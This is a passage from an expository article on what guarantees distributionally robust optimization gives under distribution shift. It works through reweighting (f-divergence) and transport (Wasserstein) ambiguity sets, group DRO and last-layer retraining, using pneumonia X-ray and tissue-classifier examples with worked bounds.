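# What guarantees against distribution shift follow from robustness in learned feature space

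## What a robustness guarantee says about new data

A machine-learning model is trained on one dataset and then used on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions the two datasets come from. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical bound on how badly the model can perform when the data change within stated limits. Some guarantees set those limits on the input, such as the pixels of an image. Others set them on the model's features, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Getting from either kind of guarantee to a claim about new data takes little further argument, and a medical example shows what that argument must account for.

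Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital scored 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network trained on NIH images scored 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on Mount Sinai images. Neither network scored significantly lower on images from the third system, in Indiana, than on new images from its own hospital, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest drop.

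The hospitals differed in several ways at once. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were also older, with an average age of 63 against 47 at NIH. At NIH, a program with handwritten rules extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, while at Mount Sinai a program was trained on 405 hand-labelled reports and then labelled the rest. The images also differed enough that a network Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two.

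Each training pair consists of an input x and its correct label y, drawn from the training distribution P. The pairs that arise in use come from the deployment distribution Q. A loss function scores each prediction, with higher scores for worse predictions, and the risk R(f, Q) is the average loss of a model f over Q. The hospital that buys the classifier cares about R(f, Q). The classifier's developer has only a sample from P, and the standard training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss on that sample.

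That leaves two gaps, which Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. The sample may be too small to represent P, which leads to overfitting, and Q may differ from P however large the sample is. Another million X-rays from Mount Sinai would reduce overfitting but not the difference between Mount Sinai's X-rays and NIH's.

A neural network f can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where the feature map g computes the features z = g(x) from the input x, and the head h computes the output from z. In an image classifier, g is usually almost the whole network, and h is often a single linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the features.

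### How the data can change

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. Moving to a hospital with older patients is an example, provided that a given image means the same thing at any age. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a predictor remains valid in principle under such a change of population, but that nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of variation missing from the training data. Changing the scanner is close to a covariate shift, since it alters how the image looks but not the tissue. It is not exactly one, because a blurrier scanner can make two tissues look alike when the old scanner distinguished them. Castro and colleagues classify it separately, as "acquisition shift". In *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019), tumour classifiers trained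 on images from one scanner lost 21.7 percentage points of accuracy on average on images from other scanners. Randomly varying the colours of the training images cut the loss to 4.75 points.

Group proportions can change while each group stays the same. The groups may be hospitals, kinds of patient or the classes themselves, and a change in class proportions is called a prevalence shift. A prevalence shift can change the probability of a label given the same input, even when the disease looks exactly as it did before. Suppose that a certain shadow is five times as common in X-rays with pneumonia as in X-rays without. At Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has about a 72% probability of pneumonia. At NIH's 1.2%, the probability is about 6%. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct for the shift by weighting each training example by the ratio of its class's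 new frequency to the old one.

When the labelling rule changes, the same input, or the same features, get different labels. Prevalence shift is a mild, correctable form of this change, but other forms are worse. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an American online retailer that trained a model to predict which customers would stop buying. After the period covered by the training data, the retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the AUC of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The mix of customers had changed. In addition, customers who got large discounts by email had been more likely to leave before the promotion but were more likely to stay after it. The old data contained no sign of this reversal. A similar problem arises in medicine when two hospitals grade the same image differently.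 Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the grading changed, and suggest that relabelling images may be necessary.

The distinction matters in practice because, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a method that works against acquisition shift can fail against prevalence shift.

### The basic inequality

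Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution P with a set of distributions, the ambiguity set U. Usually U contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data, and the distance used to measure that radius determines whether these distributions reweight the training examples or move them. A model's worst-case risk is its highest risk on any distribution in U, and DRO picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many papers a newsvendor should stock when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

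Every guarantee of this type rests on one inequality:

If Q ∈ U, then R(f, Q) ≤ sup { R(f, Q′) : Q′ ∈ U }.

The right-hand side is the worst-case risk ("sup" is the maximum, or the value that the risks approach if none attains it). The inequality holds because Q is one of the distributions included in the worst case, so its risk cannot be higher. This is true for any architecture of f, any distance that defines U and any training method, so a model trained with plain ERM satisfies the inequality too. DRO training lowers the right-hand side.

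An inequality that is true by definition gives no information about hospitals by itself. We also need to know whether Q lies in U (coverage) and whether the worst-case risk is low enough to be useful (tightness).

A larger set U covers more distributions, but it can also raise the bound, which is the highest error over U. In an invented example, U contains the distributions of three hospitals, where a classifier gets 5%, 12% and 20% of images wrong. The bound is 20%, and it holds at all three. Adding a distribution that no hospital could produce, the first hospital's images with every label swapped, raises the bound to 95%, because the classifier gets 95% of those images wrong. The bound still holds at all three hospitals, but it is too high to be useful. Removing the third hospital from the original set lowers the bound to 12%, but that bound is false at the third hospital, where the error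 is still 20%.

Ambiguity sets can easily include impossible distributions, partly because sets with a simple mathematical shape are easier to optimize over. In *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, Awad and Atia (2022) deliberately enlarge their set to get a formula they can compute, and the larger set includes mathematical objects that are not probability distributions. Their bound still holds because enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum. Sets that fix only the mean and variance of the data, as Scarf's did, include very different distributions that share those values. Blanchet and colleagues observe that such a set therefore still contains distributions far from P even when the sample is huge and the tolerances are close to zero. Sets with a radius do shrink, but *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) reports that their worst cases are also often meaningless noise that doesn't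 resemble real data.

Coverage is the harder condition, because it concerns data that the developer has not seen. Much of the DRO literature avoids this difficulty by requiring the ambiguity set to cover P, the distribution that generated the training data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) defines a good ambiguity set as one that contains P with high confidence. This requirement addresses overfitting, and the radius it calls for shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, find that most existing bounds have this form, and the survey by Kuhn and colleagues expressly excludes guarantees that carry over from one distribution to a different one. A DRO theorem may therefore be correct but provide no guarantee for data from a second hospital.

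Covering a Q that differs from P requires outside knowledge of the shift. Awad and Atia use unlabelled inputs collected at the place of deployment and assume that the labelling rule is the same there. From these, they calculate a radius large enough to include Q with high probability. Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any knowledge of the shift.

If Q lies outside U, the guarantee no longer applies, though the bound may still hold. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes this point for the case without shift: coverage is sufficient but not necessary for the bound to hold, so the smallest radius that yields a correct bound can be smaller than the smallest one that yields coverage. That smaller radius depends on the loss and the problem, and it needs a separate justification. Li and colleagues offer one for a Q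 just outside U. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit a data point moves, a Q at distance d from U adds at most L·d to the risk. This helps only if one can estimate d.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what we know without it. When two classes are equally common, a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5, so an upper bound of 0.6 on the error is vacuous. Which bounds are vacuous depends on the task. At NIH, 1.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, so a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is wrong 1.2% of the time, and a guarantee of at most 5% error would be vacuous. Vacuous bounds are common for neural networks. *CalPro* (2026), a work on predicting protein structures, dismisses the usual guarantees under shift, which rest on how fast a model's output can change, as vacuous for deep networks.

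A bound or a model is conservative if it gives up accuracy to protect against distributions that do not occur. The 95% bound in the invented case is conservative because of the swapped labels. The effect on a model is more tangible, since training against shifts that never occur can make it perform worse on the data it does receive. According to Li and colleagues, a larger radius protects against more shifts but is more conservative, while a small one may leave Q outside the set. Even when U is defined in a network's features, someone still has to show that the change from one hospital to the next leaves the features inside the set, and that the set does not consist mostly of feature values that no image would produce.

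### A classifier with two features

A small example lets us compare guarantees by calculation. A network classifies tissue images by whether they contain a tumour. Its feature map produces two numbers, z1, which carries the disease signal, and z2, which carries the style of the scanner.

Real networks have hundreds of features and do not separate them so neatly, but they do encode information about both the tissue and the medical centre. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 networks trained on large collections of tissue images. Using only the features, a simple nearest-neighbour rule could tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.93 to 0.99. The same rule could identify the medical centre that supplied the image with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00.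 Earlier, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) found that in nine of ten such networks, an image's closest neighbours in feature space shared its medical centre more often than its type of cancer.

The head in the example is linear with weights (1, 0.5), so it computes the score

s = z1 + 0.5·z2

and answers "tumour" if s is positive. A perfect head would presumably ignore the scanner. This one does not, because in its training data most of the tumours came from one scanner, and under ERM any feature that helps on the training data earns a weight. Zech and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They assembled training sets in which one hospital had about ten times the pneumonia rate of the other, and the resulting networks did better on new data from the same two hospitals than a network from a balanced set.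 The gain did not carry over to Indiana. Grisi and colleagues saw linear heads deteriorate in the same way as they strengthened the correlation between medical centre and diagnosis in the training data.

All three kinds of shift have a counterpart here. A new scanner changes z2 but not z1 or the diagnosis. A change in prevalence alters how many images belong to each class but not the features of each class. Under a labelling-rule change, the same pair (z1, z2) gets a different label, perhaps because pathologists at the new hospital use different criteria to separate benign from malignant.

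Let y be +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The hinge loss for a score s is max(0, 1 − y·s). It is zero when the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and it grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. A tumour image with features (0.6, −0.4) has a score of 0.4 and a loss of 0.6, even though it is classified correctly. A tumour image with features (−0.3, 0.2) has a score of −0.2, so it is misclassified, and its loss is 1.2.

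Every wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, and no answer has a loss below 0, so any upper bound on the average hinge loss is also an upper bound on the error rate. In the example, the average hinge loss on the training data is 0.10, and the sample is large enough to treat this as the risk under P. The classifier is therefore wrong on at most 10% of images from P. Guessing has an error rate of 0.5 because the two classes are equally common, so a bound on the average hinge loss under a shifted Q is informative about the error rate only if it is below 0.5.

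## Ambiguity sets that reweight the training data

The simplest way to turn P into another distribution is to reweight it. Some kinds of example become more common and others rarer, but the examples themselves stay the same. The weight r(x, y) is the probability of a pair under the new distribution Q divided by its probability under P, so a kind of X-ray that becomes three times as common has a weight of 3. Weights are never negative, and they average 1 over P. The risk under Q is then a weighted average of losses under P:

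R(f, Q) = E_P[ r(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where ℓ is the loss and E_P denotes the average over P.

An f-divergence measures how far the weights stray from 1. Its definition starts from a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 (the "f" in the name, written φ here because f already denotes the model):

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ φ(r(x, y)) ].

Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-squared divergence. An f-divergence ball contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most the radius ρ. On a training set of n examples, the worst case is the choice of n weights that average 1, keep the divergence within ρ and make the weighted loss as high as possible, so the examples with the highest losses get the largest weights.

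### The worst tenth of the population

In the simplest case, φ is zero up to some cap and infinite beyond it. With a cap of 10, no kind of example may become more than ten times as common as it was. The worst case puts a weight of 10 on the tenth of the population with the highest losses and a weight of 0 on everyone else. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the general version, where the cap is 1/α and the ball contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of P. The worst-case risk is then the average loss over the share α with the highest losses, and nobody has to specify that subpopulation in advance.

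Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong. The worst tenth of the population contains all of these errors, which make up half of it, so the worst-case error is 50%. In the worst twentieth, every image is misclassified, so the worst-case error is 100%. When there are two equally common classes, neither bound is better than random guessing.

Other divergences give less extreme results, but the bound still rises quickly. For a chi-squared ball of radius ρ, *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) bounds the worst-case risk by the ordinary risk plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. With a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.5, the bound is 26.8%.

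The hospitals from the pneumonia study show how large a cap a shift may need. If prevalence were the only difference between them, going from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to NIH's 1.2% would make X-rays without pneumonia 1.5 times as common. A cap of 1.5 would then be enough, and a 5% error rate could rise to 7.5% at most. Going from NIH to Mount Sinai would make X-rays with pneumonia 28.5 times as common, which requires a cap of 28.5 and raises the bound for the same classifier to 100%.

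### The cost in data

Estimating the worst-case risk from a sample can take much more data than estimating an average. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed as the sample grows, so that the ball still covers distributions other than P. They study divergences for which φ(t) grows like t^k, with k above 1. A smaller k penalizes large weights less, so the ball is larger.

Let k* = k/(k − 1). For bounded losses and a model class of limited complexity, they prove that the worst-case risk of the DRO-trained model exceeds the best achievable in its class by at most the order of

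n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n, so no other training method can improve on this rate for every distribution. At k = 2 the rate is n^(−1/2), as in ordinary learning, and halving the excess takes four times as much data. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving takes eight times as much. At k = 1.25 it takes 32 times as much.

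The slowdown comes from rare, large losses. A loss that occurs once in ten thousand cases hardly affects the average but can dominate the worst case, and a sample of a thousand will probably not contain it. On a single well-behaved distribution, Duchi and Namkoong recover the usual n^(−1/2) rate even for small k. Zhou and Liu point out that Duchi and Namkoong's upper bound is infinite for some very simple classes, such as classifiers that output "yes" on one interval of a line. Zhou and Liu's own bound covers that case, at the slower rate of n^(−1/(2k*)).

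These theorems do not specify how to choose φ and ρ, which Duchi and Namkoong call an open question. As a heuristic, they suggest splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets and choosing the φ and ρ that give the best performance on the worst-performing set.

### Why the robust classifier is often the ordinary one

Classifiers raise a more basic problem. Their error rate is what matters in use, and it is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that over any f-divergence ball, the worst-case error rate rises with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%.

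The proof averages the weights in any worst case, separately over the wrong answers and the right answers. This leaves the weighted loss unchanged, because the loss is constant within each set, and cannot increase the divergence, because φ is convex. So some worst case uses only two weights, and the worst-case error depends only on the classifier's error rate. A classifier with a 4% error rate has a lower worst-case error than one with 5%, whichever examples each gets wrong, unless both worst-case errors are 100%. Choosing the lowest worst-case error therefore means choosing the lowest ordinary error, except in such ties, where the criterion cannot distinguish the classifiers.

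In practice, developers train on smoother losses such as the hinge loss, so the collapse is not automatic. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO with the common losses still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. With limited data and a limited model, any point where DRO training can settle is also one where ERM could settle with a steeper loss, and the steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers. They trained linear models to predict income, using a Kullback-Leibler ball. The ordinary error was 15.3% with ERM and 15.4% with DRO. Under the worst change in class proportions within the same radius, the error was 30.4% for both.

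To avoid the collapse, the ambiguity set must prevent the weights from singling out misclassified examples. Hu and colleagues group the data into categories and allow only the category proportions to change, so every example in a category gets the same weight. On the income data, with the classes as categories, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose to 18.7%.

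In a hypothetical example, two classifiers both have a 5% error rate. The first gets 5% wrong in every group, while the second gets 4% wrong in a group that makes up nine tenths of the data and 14% wrong in the remaining tenth. Over the worst tenth of the population, regardless of group, both have a 50% error rate. If only the group proportions can change, their worst-case error rates are 5% and 14%, respectively.

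### Group DRO and networks that fit everything

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply this idea to deep networks as group DRO. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of a list of known groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks and cannot exceed the highest of them, so the worst-case risk is the risk on the worst group. Researchers define the groups using knowledge of what is likely to change. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they have had, since the frequency of each combination can change as clinical practice evolves.

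Group DRO can be much more accurate on the worst group than DRO that ignores groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on census data with a shift in education levels. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ERM, 3% with a form of DRO that ignores groups, and 56% with group DRO.

Large neural networks bring a new difficulty, which Sagawa and colleagues studied using three datasets in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". The table gives percent accuracy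 on the worst group in new data.

| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both methods fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups. Once every loss is close to zero, so is every weighted average of the losses, and changing the weights barely changes the training objective. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains on all three datasets only when they stopped training early, which lowered average accuracy by one to three points. A much stronger penalty on large parameters also worked on the two image datasets.

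Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that in some models the example weights do not affect the final trained model. One case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained on squared error. Each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of these multiples. The total change in the parameters is therefore always a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, then from a given starting point exactly one such change fits all the examples. Training that reaches zero error therefore ends at the same parameters for any choice of weights.

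Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, where the gap between the reweighted model and the ERM model shrinks to zero as the width grows. A penalty on the parameters helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The theorems assume long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks. The Waterbirds result under standard training shows that real networks do not match the theory exactly.

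### Reweighting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting takes less compute because it retrains only the head h. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes its feature map g and fits a new linear head on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. The method assumes that the ERM-trained network has learned the useful features but relies too heavily on the misleading ones. In the tissue example, retraining the head on data in which scanner and diagnosis are unrelated should reduce the weight on z2.

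In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the head on held-out data gave significant gains over ERM only when those data were better balanced than the training data. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the two stages of training. Other researchers had reported gains even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that retraining the head helped in itself. Two methods that need no group labels improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

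This is consistent with the theorems of Zhai and colleagues, which describe the limit of training. For linear classifiers, that limit is the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, again regardless of the weights. Hill and colleagues found that the retrained head was still far from this boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, so the balance of the data can affect the classifier in practice even where it would not change the limit.

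Retraining the head may fail when some groups are very small, because they limit the size of a balanced dataset. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that the few remaining examples may no longer represent their groups. On most of their datasets, the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. They found that choosing between models or training settings is also unreliable with validation groups this small.

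### Inputs that the training data lack

Reweighting multiplies the probabilities under P, so it cannot give positive probability to an input that has none. If Q includes such inputs, it lies outside every f-divergence ball around P, however large the radius.

Even when two distributions overlap slightly, the required weights can be very large. Zech and colleagues' network told the two hospitals' X-rays apart so reliably that the images it classifies as NIH images make up more than 99.9% of NIH's data and less than 0.1% of Mount Sinai's. To reweight Mount Sinai's data to match NIH's, these images need an average weight of about 1,000. With a cap that high, any classifier that gets even 0.1% of Mount Sinai's images wrong has a worst-case error of 100%.

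In Duchi and Namkoong's digit-recognition experiment, DRO reduced the error on typed digits more when the training data included some of them. They trained linear classifiers on features from a small neural network, using mostly or entirely handwritten digits, and tested them on typed ones. When typed digits made up 10% of the training data, DRO reduced the error on typed digits from 2.1% to 0.61%. With no typed digits in training, DRO reduced the error only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and the error on the digit 6 rose from 35.63% to 38.39%.

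Knowing the groups does not solve this problem, because group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. In one test in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), blond men never wear glasses in the training images but always do in the test images. Even a milder change, to the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group, caused most existing methods to lose a notable amount of worst-group accuracy in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

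Delzer and Bender had the most consistent success with a method that alters training images until the network's prediction changes, then has a human expert or a second model label the new images. This can supply examples for a group that has none in the training data, which neither group DRO nor deep feature reweighting can do.

### The same ball in feature space

The limit on new inputs is different in feature space, because two images with different pixels can have the same features. Let P_g be the distribution of the feature-label pairs (g(x), y) when (x, y) comes from P, and define Q_g in the same way. The loss of the model h(g(x)) depends only on the features and the label, so for any fixed g, any f-divergence and any radius, the worst-case risk over the ball around P equals the worst-case risk over the ball around P_g.

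Any weights w(z, y) on feature-label pairs define weights on the inputs, r(x, y) = w(g(x), y), which give each input the weight of its features. The divergence and the weighted loss are unchanged, so the worst-case loss in input space is at least as high as in feature space.

Given any weights r(x, y) on inputs, we can replace each weight with the average over all inputs that share the same features and label, using the same averaging step as Hu and colleagues. The loss is constant over those inputs, so averaging does not change the weighted loss, and by convexity the divergence stays within the radius. The worst case in feature space is therefore at least as high as the worst case in input space, and the two are equal.

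The bound computed from features thus has the same value but applies to more distributions. By the averaging step, D(Q_g‖P_g) is never larger than D(Q‖P), so every Q in the original ball satisfies the feature-space condition. A Q made up entirely of new inputs also satisfies it, as long as its feature-label pairs are a mild reweighting of the old ones.

A simplified version of the tissue classifier shows the difference. Suppose z1 and z2 can each be only 1 or −1. A third scanner produces images whose pixels match nothing in the training data, but the feature map gives them the same four pairs of values as the training images. In the new images, style is no longer correlated with diagnosis, and all four pairs are equally common.

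| Features (z1, z2) | Label | Share in training | Share with new scanner | Weight | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | tumour | 40% | 25% | 0.625 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | tumour | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) | normal | 40% | 25% | 0.625 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | normal | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The average hinge loss in training is 0.10, as before. The new scanner lies outside every ball in input space, but a cap of 2.5 in feature space is enough to include it. The worst-case hinge loss at that cap is 0.25, so the error rate on the new scanner is at most 25%, half that of guessing. The actual average hinge loss there is exactly 0.25, so the bound on the loss is tight.

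Q can be in the ball only if every combination of features and label it contains also occurs in the training data. If the new hospital also sees a rare tumour that the feature map cannot distinguish from normal tissue, images of that tumour have the features (−1, −1), which occur in the training data. But no training example combines those features with the label "tumour", so this Q is outside the ball.

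Real features may also differ too much between hospitals for the bound to be useful. Suppose a rule uses the features to tell two centres apart and identifies each correctly 91% of the time, the lowest balanced accuracy that Grisi and colleagues found for pathology networks. Features that make up 9% of one centre's data then make up 91% of the other's, so reweighting the first centre's data to match the second gives them an average weight of about ten. As before, this corresponds to the worst tenth of the population, where a 5% error rate gives a bound of 50%.

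Reweighting also doesn't account for how far the features have moved. If the new scanner changes z2 from −1 to −1.1, the score changes by only 0.05. But no training image has a z2 of −1.1, so the new distribution is outside every f-divergence ball, just as it would be if z2 had moved to −100.

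## Ambiguity sets that move the training data

Moving training examples, instead of reweighting them, can produce inputs that are not in the training data. A transport plan from P to Q specifies how much probability moves from each point x to each point x′. A cost function c(x′, x) assigns a number to moving one unit of probability from x to x′. The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) is the smallest average of c over all plans from P to Q, and the Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

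The usual cost is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from x to x′. In the tissue example, if a scanner changes z2 from −1 to −1.1, Q is therefore at most 0.1 from P.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) assigns an infinite transport cost to changing a label, so only the inputs move and every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as P.

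### A price on movement

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks like a search over infinitely many candidates, but duality breaks it into a separate problem for each training example. Fix a price γ ≥ 0 per unit of transport cost, and define

φ_γ(x, y) = sup over x′ of { ℓ(f(x′), y) − γ·c(x′, x) }.

This is the highest loss that moving the example can produce, minus the price of the move.

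Now take any Q in the ball and the cheapest plan from P to Q. The risk under Q equals the average of "loss minus price" over the plan, plus the average price. The first part is at most the average of φ_γ, and the second is at most γρ. Therefore, for every price γ,

R(f, Q) ≤ γρ + E_P[ φ_γ(x, y) ].

When the loss and transport cost are continuous, minimizing the right-hand side over the transport penalty gives exactly the worst-case risk. This is a known duality result, and Sinha and colleagues give an alternative proof.

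If the cost is a distance and the loss has Lipschitz constant L, then at the price γ = L no move pays, because each unit of distance adds at most L to the loss and costs L. So φ_γ is just the ordinary loss, and

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + L·ρ.

*First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of inequality directly from the transport plan and uses it to obtain a guarantee for ERM under shift. If we ignore sampling error and assume that every model in the class has the same L, the ERM model's risk rises by at most Lρ from P to Q, and no other model's risk falls by more than Lρ. Since the ERM model has the lowest risk on P, its risk on Q is at most 2Lρ higher than that of the best model for Q, even without robust training. Li and colleagues give an example in which ERM's excess loss grows in proportion to the distance, so no general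 bound for ERM can grow more slowly.

### The exact value for a linear head

In the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, the inequality becomes an equality when the loss is convex and the data can take any value in the space. The worst-case risk then equals the training loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant. For the hinge loss and a linear head, this constant is the dual norm of the weights, which is the most the score can change when the features move by one unit.

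The dual norm depends on how one measures movement. With weights (1, 0.5) and Euclidean distance, the dual norm is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in z1 and z2, the dual norm is the larger weight, 1. If the distance is the larger of the two absolute changes, the dual norm is the sum of the weights, 1.5.

Let the two features be the data that move. With an average hinge loss of 0.10 in training and Euclidean cost, a radius of 0.2 gives a worst-case loss of

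0.10 + 0.2 × 1.118 = 0.324,

so the error rate is at most 32% on any distribution in the ball. That is informative, since guessing has an error rate of 50%. A radius of 0.5 gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 1.118 = 0.659, which is vacuous. The bound stops being informative at a radius of about 0.36.

The hinge loss accounts for part of this. In the simplified data from the reweighting example, 80% of the images have a score of 1.5 on the correct side and the other 20% have a score of 0.5. Multiplying both weights by two thirds changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the sign of the score. The training loss rises to 0.133, but the dual norm falls to 0.745, and the bounds become 0.282 and 0.506.

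These are also the exact worst-case error rates. An image is misclassified once it crosses the decision boundary, and its distance from the boundary is its score divided by the norm of the weights. That distance is 0.447 for the low-scoring fifth and 1.342 for the rest. With a budget of 0.2, moving the whole low-scoring fifth uses 0.089, and the remaining 0.111 moves another 8.2% of the images, for a total error of 28.2%. At a radius of 0.5, the total error is 50.6%. A better proof would not improve the guarantee at that radius, because the ball contains distributions on which this classifier does no better than guessing.

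DRO training with a linear head minimizes the training loss plus ρ times the norm of the weights. This penalty on large weights is a standard form of regularization. Kuhn and colleagues treat the link between robustness and regularization as general, although the exact formula requires a convex loss.

### An average budget and a limit for each example

The radius ρ of a Wasserstein ball limits the average distance that examples move, so an adversary choosing the worst distribution can leave most examples alone and move a few very far. Kuhn and colleagues prove the exact formula using distributions of this kind, in which a share q of the probability moves a distance of ρ/q and q shrinks towards zero. In data where both features are 1 or −1, a radius of 0.2 allows 1% of the images to move by 20 units, or 0.1% by 200.

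Adversarial training instead limits how far each training example can move. It finds the worst perturbation of each example within a fixed radius and trains on that. This is also a form of DRO, using the distance W∞, which measures the largest movement in a transport plan instead of the average. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case risk over a W∞ ball equals the highest loss within the ball's radius of each training example, averaged over the examples.

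An average cannot exceed a maximum, so every distribution in a W∞ ball is also in the ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The per-example bound is therefore never higher than the ordinary Wasserstein bound, and it can be much lower. The table gives both bounds for the simplified data with weights (1, 0.5).

| Radius | What it limits | Worst-case hinge loss | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
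| 0.2 | average movement | 0.324 | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | each example's movement | 0.145 | 0% |
| 0.5 | average movement | 0.659 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | each example's movement | 0.259 | 20% |

With a per-example limit of 0.2, every score falls by at most 0.224, too little to flip a score of 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, scores fall by up to 0.559, and the classifier misclassifies the low-scoring fifth of examples.

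Sinha and colleagues connect the two approaches in a method for training neural networks. They fix the penalty γ for moving data, rather than the radius, and usually measure moves by squared distance. For each training example, the algorithm searches for the input that maximizes the loss minus the penalty for the move, then updates the network on that input. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough, this objective has a single peak, which is easy to find. A high penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the method is reliable only for small to moderate amounts of robustness. The smoothness condition also excludes networks built from the common ReLU units, whose output has kinks. For those networks, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

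Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. After training, the dual formula gives an upper bound (a certificate) on the worst-case risk for any radius. On the training data, this bound is tight at the radius that the perturbations found in training reach. The method was designed for perturbations too small for a person to notice, and the shift between hospitals can be much larger.

### Which shifts each set contains

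The two kinds of ball suit different shifts. The next table lists some invented changes to the simplified tissue data, with the smallest radius at which each kind of ball contains each change.

| Change at the new hospital | Average movement | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| z2 falls by 0.1 in every image | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% of images have a defect that moves them by 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1% of images are tumours that now look like normal tissue | 0.02 | 2 |
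| All four combinations of features become equally common | 0.6 | 2 |
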